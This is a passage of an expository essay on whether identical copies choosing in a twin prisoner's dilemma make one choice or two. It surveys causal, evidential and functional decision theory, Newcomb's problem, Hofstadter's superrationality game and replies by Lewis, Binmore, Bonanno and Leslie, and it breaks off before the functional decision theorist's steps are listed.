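# Do Identical Decision Procedures Make One Choice for All Copies?

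## Copies, decision procedures and the prisoner's dilemma

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Game theory covers cases where the result depends on the choices of several agents. Usually the other player is a stranger whose choice one can only guess. The situation is different when the other player is a copy, meaning an agent made or selected to reach decisions in the same way as oneself.

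Suppose an engineer copies an agent and puts the two in separate rooms that look exactly alike. Each room has a "cooperate" button, which sends 2 dollars to the agent in the other room, and a "defect" button, which pays 1 dollar to the agent who presses it. Each agent must press one button, once, and cannot send the other a message. Each knows all of this, including that the other is a copy, and each wants as much money as possible for itself. Which button should each agent press?

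The table gives the four possible results. In each cell, the first number is what the agent gets and the second is what the other agent gets.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **The agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label each payoff with a letter. R, the reward for joint cooperation, is 2, and P, the punishment for joint defection, is 1. A lone defector gets T, the temptation, which is 3, and a lone cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff, which is 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines a prisoner's dilemma as any game of this form with T > R > P > S. When the two players are copies of each other and play only once, the game is a twin prisoner's dilemma.

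Histories of the subject usually trace the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. Albert Tucker then supplied the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom can confess (defect) or stay silent (cooperate). A simple trade can have the same structure. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, but each would prefer the other's. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, the choice between keeping their cap and giving it away produces the payoffs in the table.

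### Why the standard answer is to defect

If the other agent cooperates, defecting brings 3 and cooperating brings 2. If the other agent defects, defecting brings 1 and cooperating brings 0. Defecting does better whatever the other agent does, here by 1, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. The other agent faces the same payoffs, so two agents who follow this reasoning both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 2 each from cooperating.

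To use this argument, a player needs to know his own payoffs but nothing about how the other player thinks.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. Joint cooperation fails this test because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player could go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Only joint defection passes, since a player who switched to cooperating alone would drop from 1 to 0. The test changes one player's choice while holding the other's fixed, and it is an open question whether that could ever happen with two copies.

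A mixed strategy is a plan to take each action with a certain probability, for instance by rolling a die in private. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability x and the other agent independently cooperates with probability y. Weighting the four payoffs by their probabilities gives the agent an average payoff of 1 − x + 2y. Raising x lowers this average, and an equal rise in y increases it by twice as much. The best x is therefore 0 whatever y is, so mixed strategies add no new equilibrium.

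Randomizing also wouldn't help two players who always used the same probability of cooperating. When x equals y, the average payoff is 1 + x, which is highest when both cooperate for certain. This result depends on the payoffs. If T were 5 instead of 3, two players who each cooperated with probability 3/4 would average 2.125, slightly more than the 2 from certain cooperation. In a symmetric game like this one, randomizing can beat certain cooperation only when R is less than the average of T and S.

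### What copies share, and what they do not

A decision procedure is the rule that takes an agent from what it knows and perceives to an action. In mathematical terms it is a function: it assigns one action to each input. The input is everything that the procedure works on at the moment of choice. A very simple agent might have a procedure three lines long:

1. If the other player is a copy of me, cooperate.
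2. If the other player is a stranger, defect.
3. If I cannot tell, defect.

The input here is a single fact, the identity of the other player, and the rule gives an answer for each case. The procedure of a person or a sophisticated machine would be enormously longer. It would take in perceptions and often memories, and it would include weighing arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare such a procedure to arithmetic. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, even if they differ in design, and the answer will be the same next week. (Philosophers call two agents functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Whether that is enough for them to have the same procedure is a harder question than the calculator example suggests.) A procedure that tosses a coin fits the definition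 only if the result of the toss counts as part of the input.

Copies in this sense can arise without a duplicating machine. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) give the examples of AI systems that run from the same base model and organisms that share genes. They add that agents with separate origins can arrive at similar strategies because they have worked on similar tasks. Most of these pairs will be near copies, with similar procedures that don't match on every input, whereas the engineer's two agents do.

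Two agents can have the same procedure and still want incompatible things. Suppose the procedure contains the aim "get as much money as possible for me". Both agents have that aim, but "me" refers to a different agent in each room. A dollar that goes to one is worth nothing to the other, which is why the payoffs in the table can conflict. If each agent cared instead about the total in both rooms, the dilemma would disappear. Pressing "cooperate" costs the presser 1 and gives the other 2, so it raises the total by 1 whatever the other agent does, and cooperation would dominate.

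### Causal and evidential decision theory

Dominance reasoning compares actions while holding certain facts fixed, which is legitimate only if those facts do not depend on which action one takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons before an exam that studying is wasted effort whether they will pass or fail, and concludes that they should not study. This treats passing as already settled, when studying makes it more likely.

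An agent's choice in one room has no effect on what its copy does in the other. But an agent that finds itself pressing "cooperate" learns something about what its copy is probably doing. Philosophers disagree about which of these two facts should guide the choice, and they have developed two theories as a result.

Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act whose effects one expects to be best. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. The two usually agree, since an act that is good news is usually good news because of what it causes. They can disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. A coin toss can be evidence in this way: if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, though the first toss does not affect the next.

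In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an evidential decision theorist works out the value of cooperating by supposing that she has cooperated and asking how likely the other agent is, on that supposition, to have done the same. In the payoff letters, with "Pr" for probability and a vertical bar for "given that", she compares:

- for cooperating: Pr(other cooperates | I cooperate) × R + Pr(other defects | I cooperate) × S
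- for defecting: Pr(other cooperates | I defect) × T + Pr(other defects | I defect) × P

Suppose she thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the other agent will do as she does, whichever act she takes. Her expected payoff is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 from defecting, so she cooperates. If she is certain of a match, she expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

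A causal decision theorist does the same calculation with different probabilities. Her act has no effect in the other room, so whichever option she is considering, she uses the same probability, y, that the other agent cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2y, and defecting is worth 3y + (1 − y), or 1 + 2y. Defecting is therefore better by 1 whatever the value of y, which restates the dominance argument in terms of expected payoffs. She may well believe that her copy will do what she does, but she denies that this belief bears on the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory describes cooperation in this case as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does not help bring it about.

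Each side has an awkward result to explain. A causal decision theorist who puts y at 0.9 calculates that defecting is worth 2.8, but no one who defects against a copy should expect that much, since the copy has most likely defected too. She and her copy will probably get 1 each, while a pair of evidential decision theorists gets 2 each. Evidential decision theorists, however, have to advise an agent to give up a dollar she could take, even though giving it up will not gain her any money from the other room.

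Yudkowsky and Soares also favor cooperation, but they base this on a third view, functional decision theory. According to this theory, an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is computed.

### Newcomb's problem

The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, an older and more famous case that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The contents can no longer change. Evidential decision theorists generally take only the opaque box, because doing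 so is a sign that the million is there. Causal decision theorists take both, because they get $1,000 more that way whatever the opaque box holds.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. In the engineer's rooms, the dollar for pressing "defect" corresponds to the transparent box, and the 2 dollars that may arrive from the other room correspond to the opaque box. Whether the 2 dollars arrive depends on another agent's decision, whereas the contents of Newcomb's opaque box depend on a prediction. Lewis thought this difference was slight, because the best way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of that person in a replica of the situation and watch. On this view, a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each player.

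Philosophers have not settled on an answer. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 31 percent of respondents from the profession accepted or leaned toward taking one box and 39 percent toward taking two. Among the 48 decision theorists who answered, the split was 21 percent to 73 percent. The specialists therefore lean heavily to the causal side, though the group is small and a substantial minority disagrees.

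*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends the causal side and attributes the disagreement over Newcomb's problem to the abstract way in which people describe it. Neal argues that one should clearly take both boxes in versions that someone could actually stage, where the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns and is right only fairly often. But Neal thinks that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, so she could not tell whether she was the real participant or the simulation. Even a causal decision theorist should then take one box, since her choice may be the one that determines whether the million goes in. Neal does not extend this exception to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and recommends defection there.

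### Two separate questions

Whether the agents in the two rooms will press the same button is a separate question from which button an agent should press if it knows that they will. Lewis held that it is rational to defect however alike the two players are, and however certain they are that they will decide alike, because neither player's choice has any causal effect on the other's. He therefore rejected the argument that, if only the matching results are possible, an agent should cooperate to get the better one. One can accept that copies will act in unison and still think it rational to defect.

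An agent can also cooperate without believing that her copy must do the same. The evidential decision theorist in the example above cooperated because she thought a match had a probability of 0.9. Whether copies must act alike depends on their procedures, their inputs and chance. What an agent should do about it depends on whether she should base her decision on what would be true if she cooperated or on what she would learn if she found that she had.

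## The argument that identical agents choose alike

The engineer's two agents have the same decision procedure, sit in rooms that look identical and know the same things, so it seems that they will press the same button. Many people have concluded from this that each agent should press "cooperate". The first inference is hard to fault if one accepts its premises, and most of the disagreement is about the step from there to cooperation.

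### From the same procedure to the same action

The argument for matching actions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The two agents have the same decision procedure.
2. The procedure works on the same input in both rooms.
3. The procedure is deterministic, which means that it assigns exactly one action to each input.
4. Therefore, both agents take the same action.

Let f stand for the procedure and x for the input. The agents in both rooms do f(x), and f(x) = f(x), so they act alike. This is close to a tautology, a statement that is true because of its form alone. If an engineer found the agents pressing different buttons, the right conclusion would be that the procedures differed somewhere, that one agent had perceived or remembered something the other had not, or that chance had played a part. None of these would be a counterexample, since the argument assumes the same procedure and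 input and leaves no room for chance.

The hard question is whether the premises are true of a given pair. Two copies receive different inputs if each sees a different number on its door, and a procedure with a random step violates the third premise. Some setups come close to satisfying the premises without a duplicating machine. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) mentions a thought experiment by Rich Shiffrin and colleagues in which one person plays both sides of a game in turn, taking midazolam, a drug that erases short-term memory, between the two decisions. If the drug works well enough, the same procedure receives nearly the same input twice.

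The argument concludes only that the two agents press the same button. The effects still differ, since two agents who both cooperate send money in opposite directions. The argument also does not establish which button they press. Two agents who follow the rule "if the other player is a copy of me, cooperate" will both cooperate. If the engineer changes the last word of the rule to "defect" before copying, both will defect. The three premises hold in both cases.

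### From the same action to cooperation

To get from matching actions to a recommendation, one has to add three more steps:

5. Only two results are possible: both agents cooperate, or both defect.
6. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.
7. Therefore, each agent should cooperate.

Nobody disputes the payoffs, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that two results are possible. Taken literally, the premises allow only one, because a deterministic procedure with a fixed input has a single output. If that output is "defect", joint cooperation is ruled out, just as a mismatch is. An observer who knew the procedure and the input in full could work out the result in advance. The agent can't do so yet, because she works it out by deliberating. The claim is therefore true only in the sense that she doesn't yet know whether both will cooperate or both will defect.

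Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* cites several philosophers who think that deciding requires not knowing what one will choose. One of them, Isaac Levi, held that an agent cannot predict her own choice while she is still making it. If that is right, it is not odd for an agent to treat both matching results as open even though her procedure has only one output.

The recommendation to cooperate also needs a principle that the list leaves out, namely that an agent should take the act that goes with the best of the results she cannot rule out. Evidential decision theorists accept something like this, but Lewis rejected it.

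Senci and Tohmé (2021), in *Similarity as an Extension of Symmetry and its Application to Superrationality*, trace this argument to Anatol Rapoport in 1960, Lawrence Davis in 1977 and Richmond Campbell in 1989. They describe it as relying on the players' ability to recognize that they face the same situation and that their strategies are the same. Davis defended the argument again in 1985 in "Is the Symmetry Argument Valid?"

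Two strangers in the engineer's rooms would face the same payoff table, but one might cooperate while the other defected. The argument therefore requires, besides symmetric payoffs, that the players be identical in whatever respect matters for the choice. According to Bonanno, game theorists call this the "Identicality Assumption". He gives identical twins as one example, but the assumption can also rest on something much less physical.

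### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

The best-known version of the argument involves people rather than copies. In *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, Hofstadter (1983) describes a game he proposed by mail to twenty friends. Each was to telephone him and say C (cooperate) or D (defect), which would count as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Hofstadter told his friends to consult no one and to aim only to make as much money as possible for themselves.

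Suppose that k of the other nineteen players cooperate. A player who also cooperates gets 3k dollars. A player who defects gets 5k dollars from the cooperators and 19 − k from the defectors, or 4k + 19 in all. So defecting pays k + 19 dollars more, whatever k is. Yet each player gets $57 if all twenty cooperate but $19 if all twenty defect.

Hofstadter hoped his friends would reason as follows. If reasoning alone determines what to do in this game, it gives every player the same answer. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without having to influence each other. In the same way, rational players will either all choose C or all choose D. Each player gets $57 if all choose C and $19 if all choose D, so each should choose C.

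Hofstadter called players superrational if they are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on without end. Senci and Tohmé point out that superrationality is therefore a relation between players, not a trait one person could have alone. Someone who reasons this way among people who do not has no grounds to expect them to choose as she does.

Hofstadter's argument assumes that the players are all rational and that the problem has exactly one rational answer, rather than that they run the same procedure. This is less demanding than copying in one respect, because the players can have different brains, memories and temperaments as long as these differences don't affect their answers. It is more demanding in another, because the players can count on matching only if they all reason correctly, whereas copies will match even if they reason badly,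 since they will make the same mistakes.

Fourteen of his friends defected and got $43 each, and six cooperated and got $15 each. Several of the defectors used the dominance argument. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate and lost sleep over the decision, but he could not justify cooperating because his choice would not affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, the political scientist whose computer tournaments had shown how well cooperation can do in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a game played once.

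The cooperators gave Hofstadter little comfort, because those he quotes did not use his argument either. Daniel Dennett said he would feel better with $3 from cooperating than with $10 from defecting. Charles Brenner did not want to appear in an international magazine as a defector. Chris Morgan decided by tossing a coin.

Scott Buresh came close to making the argument. He assumed that everyone else was going through the same mental process as he was. Because he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, he inferred that six or seven of the players would cooperate, which was almost exactly right. But he then treated that number as fixed, calculated the payoff of each choice, and defected. Hofstadter replied that such a calculation favors defection whatever number one starts from. He thought Buresh had overlooked that the other players would be calculating too.

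One can't learn much about ideal reasoners from this. The players were a small group of Hofstadter's friends, and he later wished his letter had stressed that all of them were rational. Still, they were bright people who read the same letter and disagreed about what reason required, so intelligence and a shared problem are evidently not enough to make people choose alike.

### The envelopes and the arithmetic

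Hofstadter denied that he believed in a kind of telepathy. He asked readers to imagine that the other players' answers are already on the table in sealed envelopes. A player who leans toward D and then changes her mind revises her opinion about what the envelopes have contained all along, without supposing that the letters inside have changed. A child makes the same ordinary inference when she corrects her answer to the division from 49 to 39 and then expects the other children to have 39 too.

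Hofstadter conceded that the phrase "If I choose C, then everyone will choose C" is misleading. Children work out the answer to a division problem rather than choosing it, and he thought his friends should have worked out their answers the same way.

The comparison with arithmetic supports the claim that ideal reasoners will match, but it fits less well with how Hofstadter arrives at C. A child cannot argue that the answer must be 49 because everyone would get a prize if all the children wrote 49. Hofstadter's player argues in roughly this way, since she settles on C by comparing how well she would do if everyone gave one answer or the other. Hofstadter could reply that the player's problem is practical, so the benefits of an answer are relevant to whether it is correct. That is reasonable, but he then needs a principle about how benefits bear on choice, and he cannot get one from the fact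 that ideal reasoners agree in arithmetic.

Game theorists can accept that rational players will all reach the same answer and still hold that the answer is to defect. Senci and Tohmé compare superrationality with what they call the Harsanyi doctrine, after the economist John Harsanyi, which holds that every fully described decision problem has a unique rational solution and that players who all know each other to be rational will reason their way to it. Harsanyi's own analysis of the prisoner's dilemma leads to joint defection. Superrationality also requires the solution to be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other result would make one player better off without making another worse off. Joint defection fails this requirement because both players would prefer joint cooperation.

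Senci and Tohmé also worry that superrational players are not really agents. A player who could have acted differently can ask what would happen if she did, and in a prisoner's dilemma she will then see the advantages of defecting. Superrational players cannot reason this way, and the paper calls them "puppets of reason". Senci and Tohmé acknowledge that some philosophers do not think freedom requires the ability to do otherwise, and anyone who holds that view has less reason to share the worry.

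Hofstadter later had doubts. His friends understood the argument and granted that it had some merit, but still rejected it. He began to wonder whether his confidence resembled confidence in the sentence "This sentence is true", which one can consistently take to be either true or false. If everyone in a group is convinced that cooperation is rational, they will all cooperate and confirm their conviction, and the same holds for a group convinced that defection is rational. Hofstadter suggested that existing logic might not decide between the two, and that one might have to adopt the rationality of cooperation as a new axiom. He guessed that civilizations which did so would be the ones to survive. If he is right, that is a reason to want people to accept the axiom, but it doesn't settle whether a single player in a single game has reason to act on it.

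### Binmore's reply

In *Why all the fuss?*, the economist Binmore (2015) considers the standard case for defection trivial and the attempts to refute it fallacious. He recalls that when his mother corrected him by asking what would happen if everybody behaved as he did, he would silently answer, "I am not everybody; I am just me". If his naughtiness was not going to affect what anyone else did, he saw no reason to care what would happen if it did.

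Binmore finds the same mistake in Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could will to be universal laws, and in Baruch Spinoza's discussion of whether a man might save his life by treachery. Spinoza answered that if reason recommended treachery, it would recommend it to all men.

Binmore calls the version of the argument with two identical players the "fallacy of the twins". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers readers to his 1994 book *Playing Fair* for an extended rebuttal.

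Spinoza's remark illustrates the weak point. If reason recommends an act to one person, it recommends the act to everyone in the same position, but this doesn't tell us which act it recommends. On the standard view, the dominance argument settles that, and both players defect. They have chosen alike, as the premises about procedure and input require, but neither has been given a reason to cooperate.

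Binmore's answer to his mother works better against everyday moralizing than against copies. The other children would not have behaved badly just because he did, and he had no reason to take his own conduct as a guide to theirs. An agent with a copy in the next room does have such a reason. She can still insist that she is only herself and that her act affects no one else's, but she cannot add that the other agent will go its own way. (The philosopher John Leslie has even argued that an agent can ensure what an exact double does without causing it.)

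Binmore grants that what everybody is doing can be a very good reason for doing the same. When everyone else drives on the left, for example, one should drive on the left. He thinks such cases help explain why so many scholars resist the standard analysis of the prisoner's dilemma. But in those cases matching the others is best whatever they do, while in the engineer's rooms an agent gains a dollar by not cooperating when its copy does.

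### What a player may believe about the other's choice

Bonanno treats the dispute as one about the players' beliefs. He starts by defining a choice as rational if it is the best one given the agent's preferences and beliefs. This definition is very permissive. For example, in 2011 the radio preacher Harold Camping predicted that God would take the chosen up to heaven on May 21, and some of his followers gave up their jobs and sold their homes to spread the news. By this definition they acted rationally, so anyone who wants to call them irrational has to find fault with their belief.

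A player might believe that the other player will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. She then expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it is rational for her to cooperate. A critic has to show that a rational player could not have this belief.

Bonanno represents a player's beliefs with a model of just two possible situations, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both defect. Suppose she has decided to cooperate and is sure that the other player cooperates too. To check her choice, she supposes that she defects instead. In the only situation where she defects, the other player also defects, so she concludes that she would have got 1 instead of 2 and is content with her choice. She reaches this conclusion because the model leaves out the two situations in which the players choose differently.

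Her beliefs are logically coherent. The usual principles for revising beliefs under a supposition constrain how one supposition fits with another, but they don't determine what she should expect the other player to do. To rule out her belief, critics need a further condition, which Bonanno calls independence. Under this condition, when a player supposes that she herself acts differently, the set of actions she thinks her opponent might be choosing must stay the same. A player who is sure that the other is cooperating must therefore stay sure of it when she supposes that she defects. The payoff she imagines from defecting is then 3, which makes cooperating look like a mistake.

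Independence is often an unstated assumption. The definition of a Nash equilibrium, for instance, compares a player's options while holding the opponent's choice fixed. Fourny describes superrational reasoning as what remains after dropping the assumption that a player can deviate alone. Bonanno reports a theorem by Oliver Board, who counts a player as rational if she does not believe that another action would give her a higher payoff. Board lets her have any beliefs about what the other player would do if she took that action. According to the theorem, his definition agrees with the standard one if and only if independence holds. Without independence, a player can be rational in Board's sense and cooperate.

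### What she thinks possible and what is causally possible

The usual argument that a player must satisfy independence relies on a difference between two kinds of possibility. An outcome is epistemically possible for a player if she cannot rule it out, and causally possible if the way the world works would allow it. A player who knows that the other player is a copy may be certain that a mismatch will not occur. But each agent has a working "defect" button, and no wire connects the two. On this view, a mismatch remains causally possible, and a rational player has to take it into account even though she is sure that it won't happen.

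Bonanno gives two cases in which the two kinds of possibility differ. In the first, a player faces a computer that will copy her choice, but she believes that it will defect whatever she does. It is therefore rational for her to defect, even though cooperating would be best for her. In the second, a player cooperates because she believes that the other player would defect if she did. This is rational given her belief, but the other player would in fact have cooperated anyway, so she would have done better by defecting. Bonanno concludes that a choice should be judged by what the player believes about its effects, not by its actual effects. This leaves open whether someone who knows the facts about copies could reasonably believe that the other agent's choice would have changed with hers.

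Part of the difficulty is that we cannot change one fact in a hypothetical and keep everything else the same. Bonanno quotes a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The father means for him to imagine that only his friends' behavior is different and the bridge is as it was. The son answers that he probably would jump, because many of his friends are levelheaded and afraid of heights, so if they all jumped, the bridge was most likely on fire.

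An agent who has cooperated with her copy faces a similar choice when she supposes that she had defected. She must either keep the copy's action fixed and give up the assumption that the two had the same procedure, the same input and no element of chance, or keep that assumption and let the copy's action change. Causal decision theorists recommend keeping the copy's action fixed.

"If I cooperate, my copy will cooperate" is an indicative conditional, and an agent who accepts the premises about procedure, input and determinism should accept it. The subjunctive version is "If I were to cooperate, my copy would cooperate", which causal decision theorists deny whenever the copy is in fact going to defect. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early defenders of causal decision theory, held that rational deliberation uses subjunctive conditionals, while Keith DeRose has argued that it uses indicative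 ones. For example, someone wondering when to go home thinks, "If I leave at 4 pm I will not be stuck in traffic". On DeRose's account, she would switch to "if I were to leave" to signal that she might well not leave then. If DeRose is right, the premises about copies support the kind of conditional that a deliberating agent needs. This helps the case for cooperation, though a causal decision theorist will answer that the grammar of deliberation cannot determine what a person has reason to do.

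### Matching by a law of nature

The defense of independence assumed that it is causally possible for copies to choose differently. Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green questioned this in a 1999 paper on symmetry arguments, which Bonanno summarizes. They added a relation called "nomic accessibility" to the usual model of a game. One situation is nomically accessible from another if everything that happens in it is consistent with the laws of nature that hold in the other. They then asked whether the laws could make it necessary for the two players to choose alike even if neither player's action causally influenced the other's.

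Bicchieri and Green suggested that this is possible, and offered an analogy from quantum mechanics. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen described pairs of particles that physicists now call entangled. By measuring one particle, a physicist can predict with certainty what the same measurement on the other will show, however far apart they are. Yet no one can use the particles to send a message. Bicchieri and Green proposed that one could construct a case in which two agents' choices are related in the same way as these measurements. They concluded that there may be a coherent way to read the identicality assumption as a claim about laws of nature, but that this reading may be controversial.

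If such a case is coherent, critics can no longer argue that a mismatch is causally possible and that a rational player must therefore allow for it. They can still argue that one player's action does not influence the other's, because Bicchieri and Green stipulate this. A causal decision theorist who relies on the absence of influence, as Lewis did, will still recommend defection.

It is also unclear how far the analogy with entangled particles applies to ordinary copies. Philosophers still argue about whether entangled particles are causally independent in every sense. The match between copies needs no exotic physics, because the engineer made both agents from one original. This shared origin explains why they act alike, just as two prints from one negative look alike. They are bound to match only given that origin and the same input. The laws of nature would have allowed a mismatch if the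 engineer had copied the original badly.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has built a theory on shared origins of this kind. He defines a "dependency equilibrium", in which the players' choices may be correlated, and joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one example. The players believe that their choices may have a common cause, not that they influence each other.

Bonanno adds that game theorists already accept such beliefs about other people. Robert Aumann gave the example of a game with three players, two of whom went to the same business school. The third does not know what the school teaches, but she may reasonably expect the other two to act alike, even though they decide separately. Bonanno sees no reason in principle why one of the two could not hold the same belief about herself and the other. He concludes that the belief behind cooperation may be far-fetched but is not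 necessarily irrational.

The third player, however, only has to forecast what the others will do, and any reliable correlation is enough for that. Each graduate has to decide what to do herself. She can fully agree with the third player's forecast and still ask whether acting differently would change the other graduate's choice. If the school is their only connection, a causal decision theorist will say that it would not, because nothing she does now can change what the school taught them both.

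## One choice in several places, or several matching choices?

From here on, we assume that the premises about copies hold for the engineer's two agents, so both will press the same button. Each agent still has to decide which button to press, and it matters to her whether the other agent's choice is a fact she cannot change or something she settles by choosing.

If each room has a whiteboard and an agent writes a line from a song on hers, the same line appears on the other board, even if the rooms are light-years apart and no signal could cross in time. She can write anything she likes, and the other board will match hers. If someone offers her ten million dollars to make the boards differ, she will fail, because the other agent will try the same tricks at the same moments. Some people conclude that she controls the distant board without causing anything there, and that she can get the other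 agent to press "cooperate" in the same way, by pressing it herself.

Causal decision theorists also expect the boards to match, so the example doesn't refute them. But it does make their reasoning look strange, because they ask what the agent would get if she defected while her copy cooperated, and she could not produce that result.

### Two choices with a common cause

On the simplest account, two agents make two choices, which match because the engineer made both agents from one original. Lewis held this view. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take $1,000 or leave it, and if he leaves it, the other prisoner gets $1 million.

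Lewis accepted that a copy's choice can be excellent evidence. He thought that almost anything with the right structure could serve as a replica for predicting what he would do, including a small working model of him or a pattern of beads on an abacus. He also granted that people who leave the thousand are justified in expecting their million. But he argued that they would have had a thousand more if they had taken it, because taking it would not have affected whether they got the million.

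On this view, an agent who cooperates alongside her copy would have got 3 if she had defected. Someone persuaded by the whiteboard example will say she would have got 1, because the copy would have defected too. The two sides disagree only about what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

Determinism makes Lewis's side harder to defend. If the past and the laws of nature together fix what an agent does, she could have acted differently only if the past or the laws had been different. If the original agent had been different before the engineer copied it, both copies would have inherited the difference. To keep the other agent's choice fixed, a causal decision theorist has to imagine a change that happens after the copying and in only one room.

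Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, responds to a dilemma that Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga built from this kind of difficulty. In the dilemma, an agent who is nearly certain that some deterministic theory of physics is true faces two bets. In the first, she wins a prize if she raises her hand and the theory is true, or if she keeps her hand down and the theory is false. Clearly she should raise it. In the second, she gets $1 million if the distant past was in a state that, according to the theory, leads to her raising her hand. She also gets $1,000 for keeping her hand down, whatever the past was like. Causal decision theorists generally say that she should keep it down, because she can't affect the past.

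Elga proved that no single set of probabilities supports both answers if the agent refuses even to suppose a combination of past and action that the theory rules out. Suppose she gives the theory a probability of 0.95 whichever act she considers. If she supposes that she raises her hand, the probability that the past was in the million-dollar state is at least 0.95. If she supposes that she keeps it down, that probability is at most 0.05. Raising her hand is then worth at least $950,000 and keeping it down at most $51,000, so she should raise it in the second bet too. The same reasoning applies to copies, with the other agent's choice in place of the distant past. An agent who refuses to suppose that the two choices differ can't begin the dominance argument.

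Fusco defends the causal answer to both bets. Elga's proof requires the agent to evaluate both bets using the same probabilities. Fusco argues that a causal decision theorist need not do this, because her opinion about what the laws predict changes as she deliberates and becomes more inclined toward one act. If this defense works, Lewis's answer can be kept in a deterministic world, but it then rests on a detailed theory of deliberation, not only on the observation that the agent's choice doesn't affect whether the money comes.

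### Guaranteeing without causing

In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), Leslie agrees that there are two choices but thinks that each guarantees the other. He imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a gigantic mirror. When he pushes against it, he feels flesh instead of glass. The universe must be symmetric and deterministic, and the hand he feels belongs to a double who is identical to him except that left and right are reversed.

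Leslie does not cause his double to do anything. If he sees a snake creeping up on the double, he runs because he fears the snake that must be behind him, and the double runs out of his own fear. Still, if Leslie wants a bird killed in the other half of the universe, he only has to throw a stone at one in his own half. He insists that his throw is more than evidence about the other stone, because if he were to throw, the double would throw too, and could not fail to. Leslie calls this relation "quasi-causation" and considers it just as good as causation for making sure that things get done.

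Unlike causation, quasi-causation runs both ways, so Leslie and his double each quasi-cause the other's throw. He illustrates this with an election in which all Democrats are exactly alike in whatever affects voting. Any one of them who goes to the polls ensures tens of millions of Democratic votes. They all ensure the same votes, so the party receives those votes only once. Leslie thinks sharing this kind of responsibility does not reduce it. In the symmetric universe, a murderer causes one death but ensures two, and Leslie could find no very strong reason to treat the second as entirely different morally from a death the murderer had caused.

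An agent in the engineer's rooms who accepts this account will cooperate, because this ensures that 2 dollars arrive from the other room. Leslie explains what is wrong with the dominance argument by comparing a replica with an actor who watches the agent and tries to copy whatever she does. She would be foolish to defect, because the actor will almost certainly follow her, even though the usual table of four results shows that defecting does better whichever button the actor presses. The table can't help her decide until she knows whether the other player's choice depends on hers.

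Lewis could accept all of this, since the agent's movements do cause the actor's. Leslie needs the further claim that a guarantee matters as much as a cause. He supports it mainly by asking readers whether they would still rely on dominance after a replica had matched their every movement for hours, however wildly they waved their arms. Most people probably feel inclined to agree with him. But this is an appeal to intuition, as Leslie more or less admits when he recommends vivid stories to get one's intuitions working properly.

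Leslie also puts a limit on what an agent can ensure. Suppose a gene causes a disease and also makes people likely to smoke. By smoking, a woman may quasi-cause her identical twin to smoke, but she does not quasi-cause her twin to have the gene or develop the disease. According to Leslie, quasi-causation applies only to behavior that arises from similar causes, never to the causes themselves.

Stopping there is sensible, but it is hard to see what justifies it. His test for ensuring something is whether it would happen if he acted. In his deterministic universe, if he threw a stone, the universe would also have started in a state that leads to a throw. By that test, he ensures the initial state as much as he ensures the double's throw. He can't object that the initial state is in the past, because he allows quasi-causation to run backward. He thinks, for example, that by choosing now he can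 quasi-cause the choice that a faster computer model of him has already made.

### One output computed in two places

Functional decision theorists explain this limit by saying that the agent decides the output of a function, and that output appears in two places because both agents compute the function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of each "subjunctively depends" on it, meaning that both would behave differently if the function had a different output.

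Two systems can be related in this way without a common cause. For example, humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe might discover arithmetic independently and build calculators that give the same answer to the same sum. But a coincidental match is not enough. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

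To decide between her two buttons, a functional decision theorist goes through the following steps:

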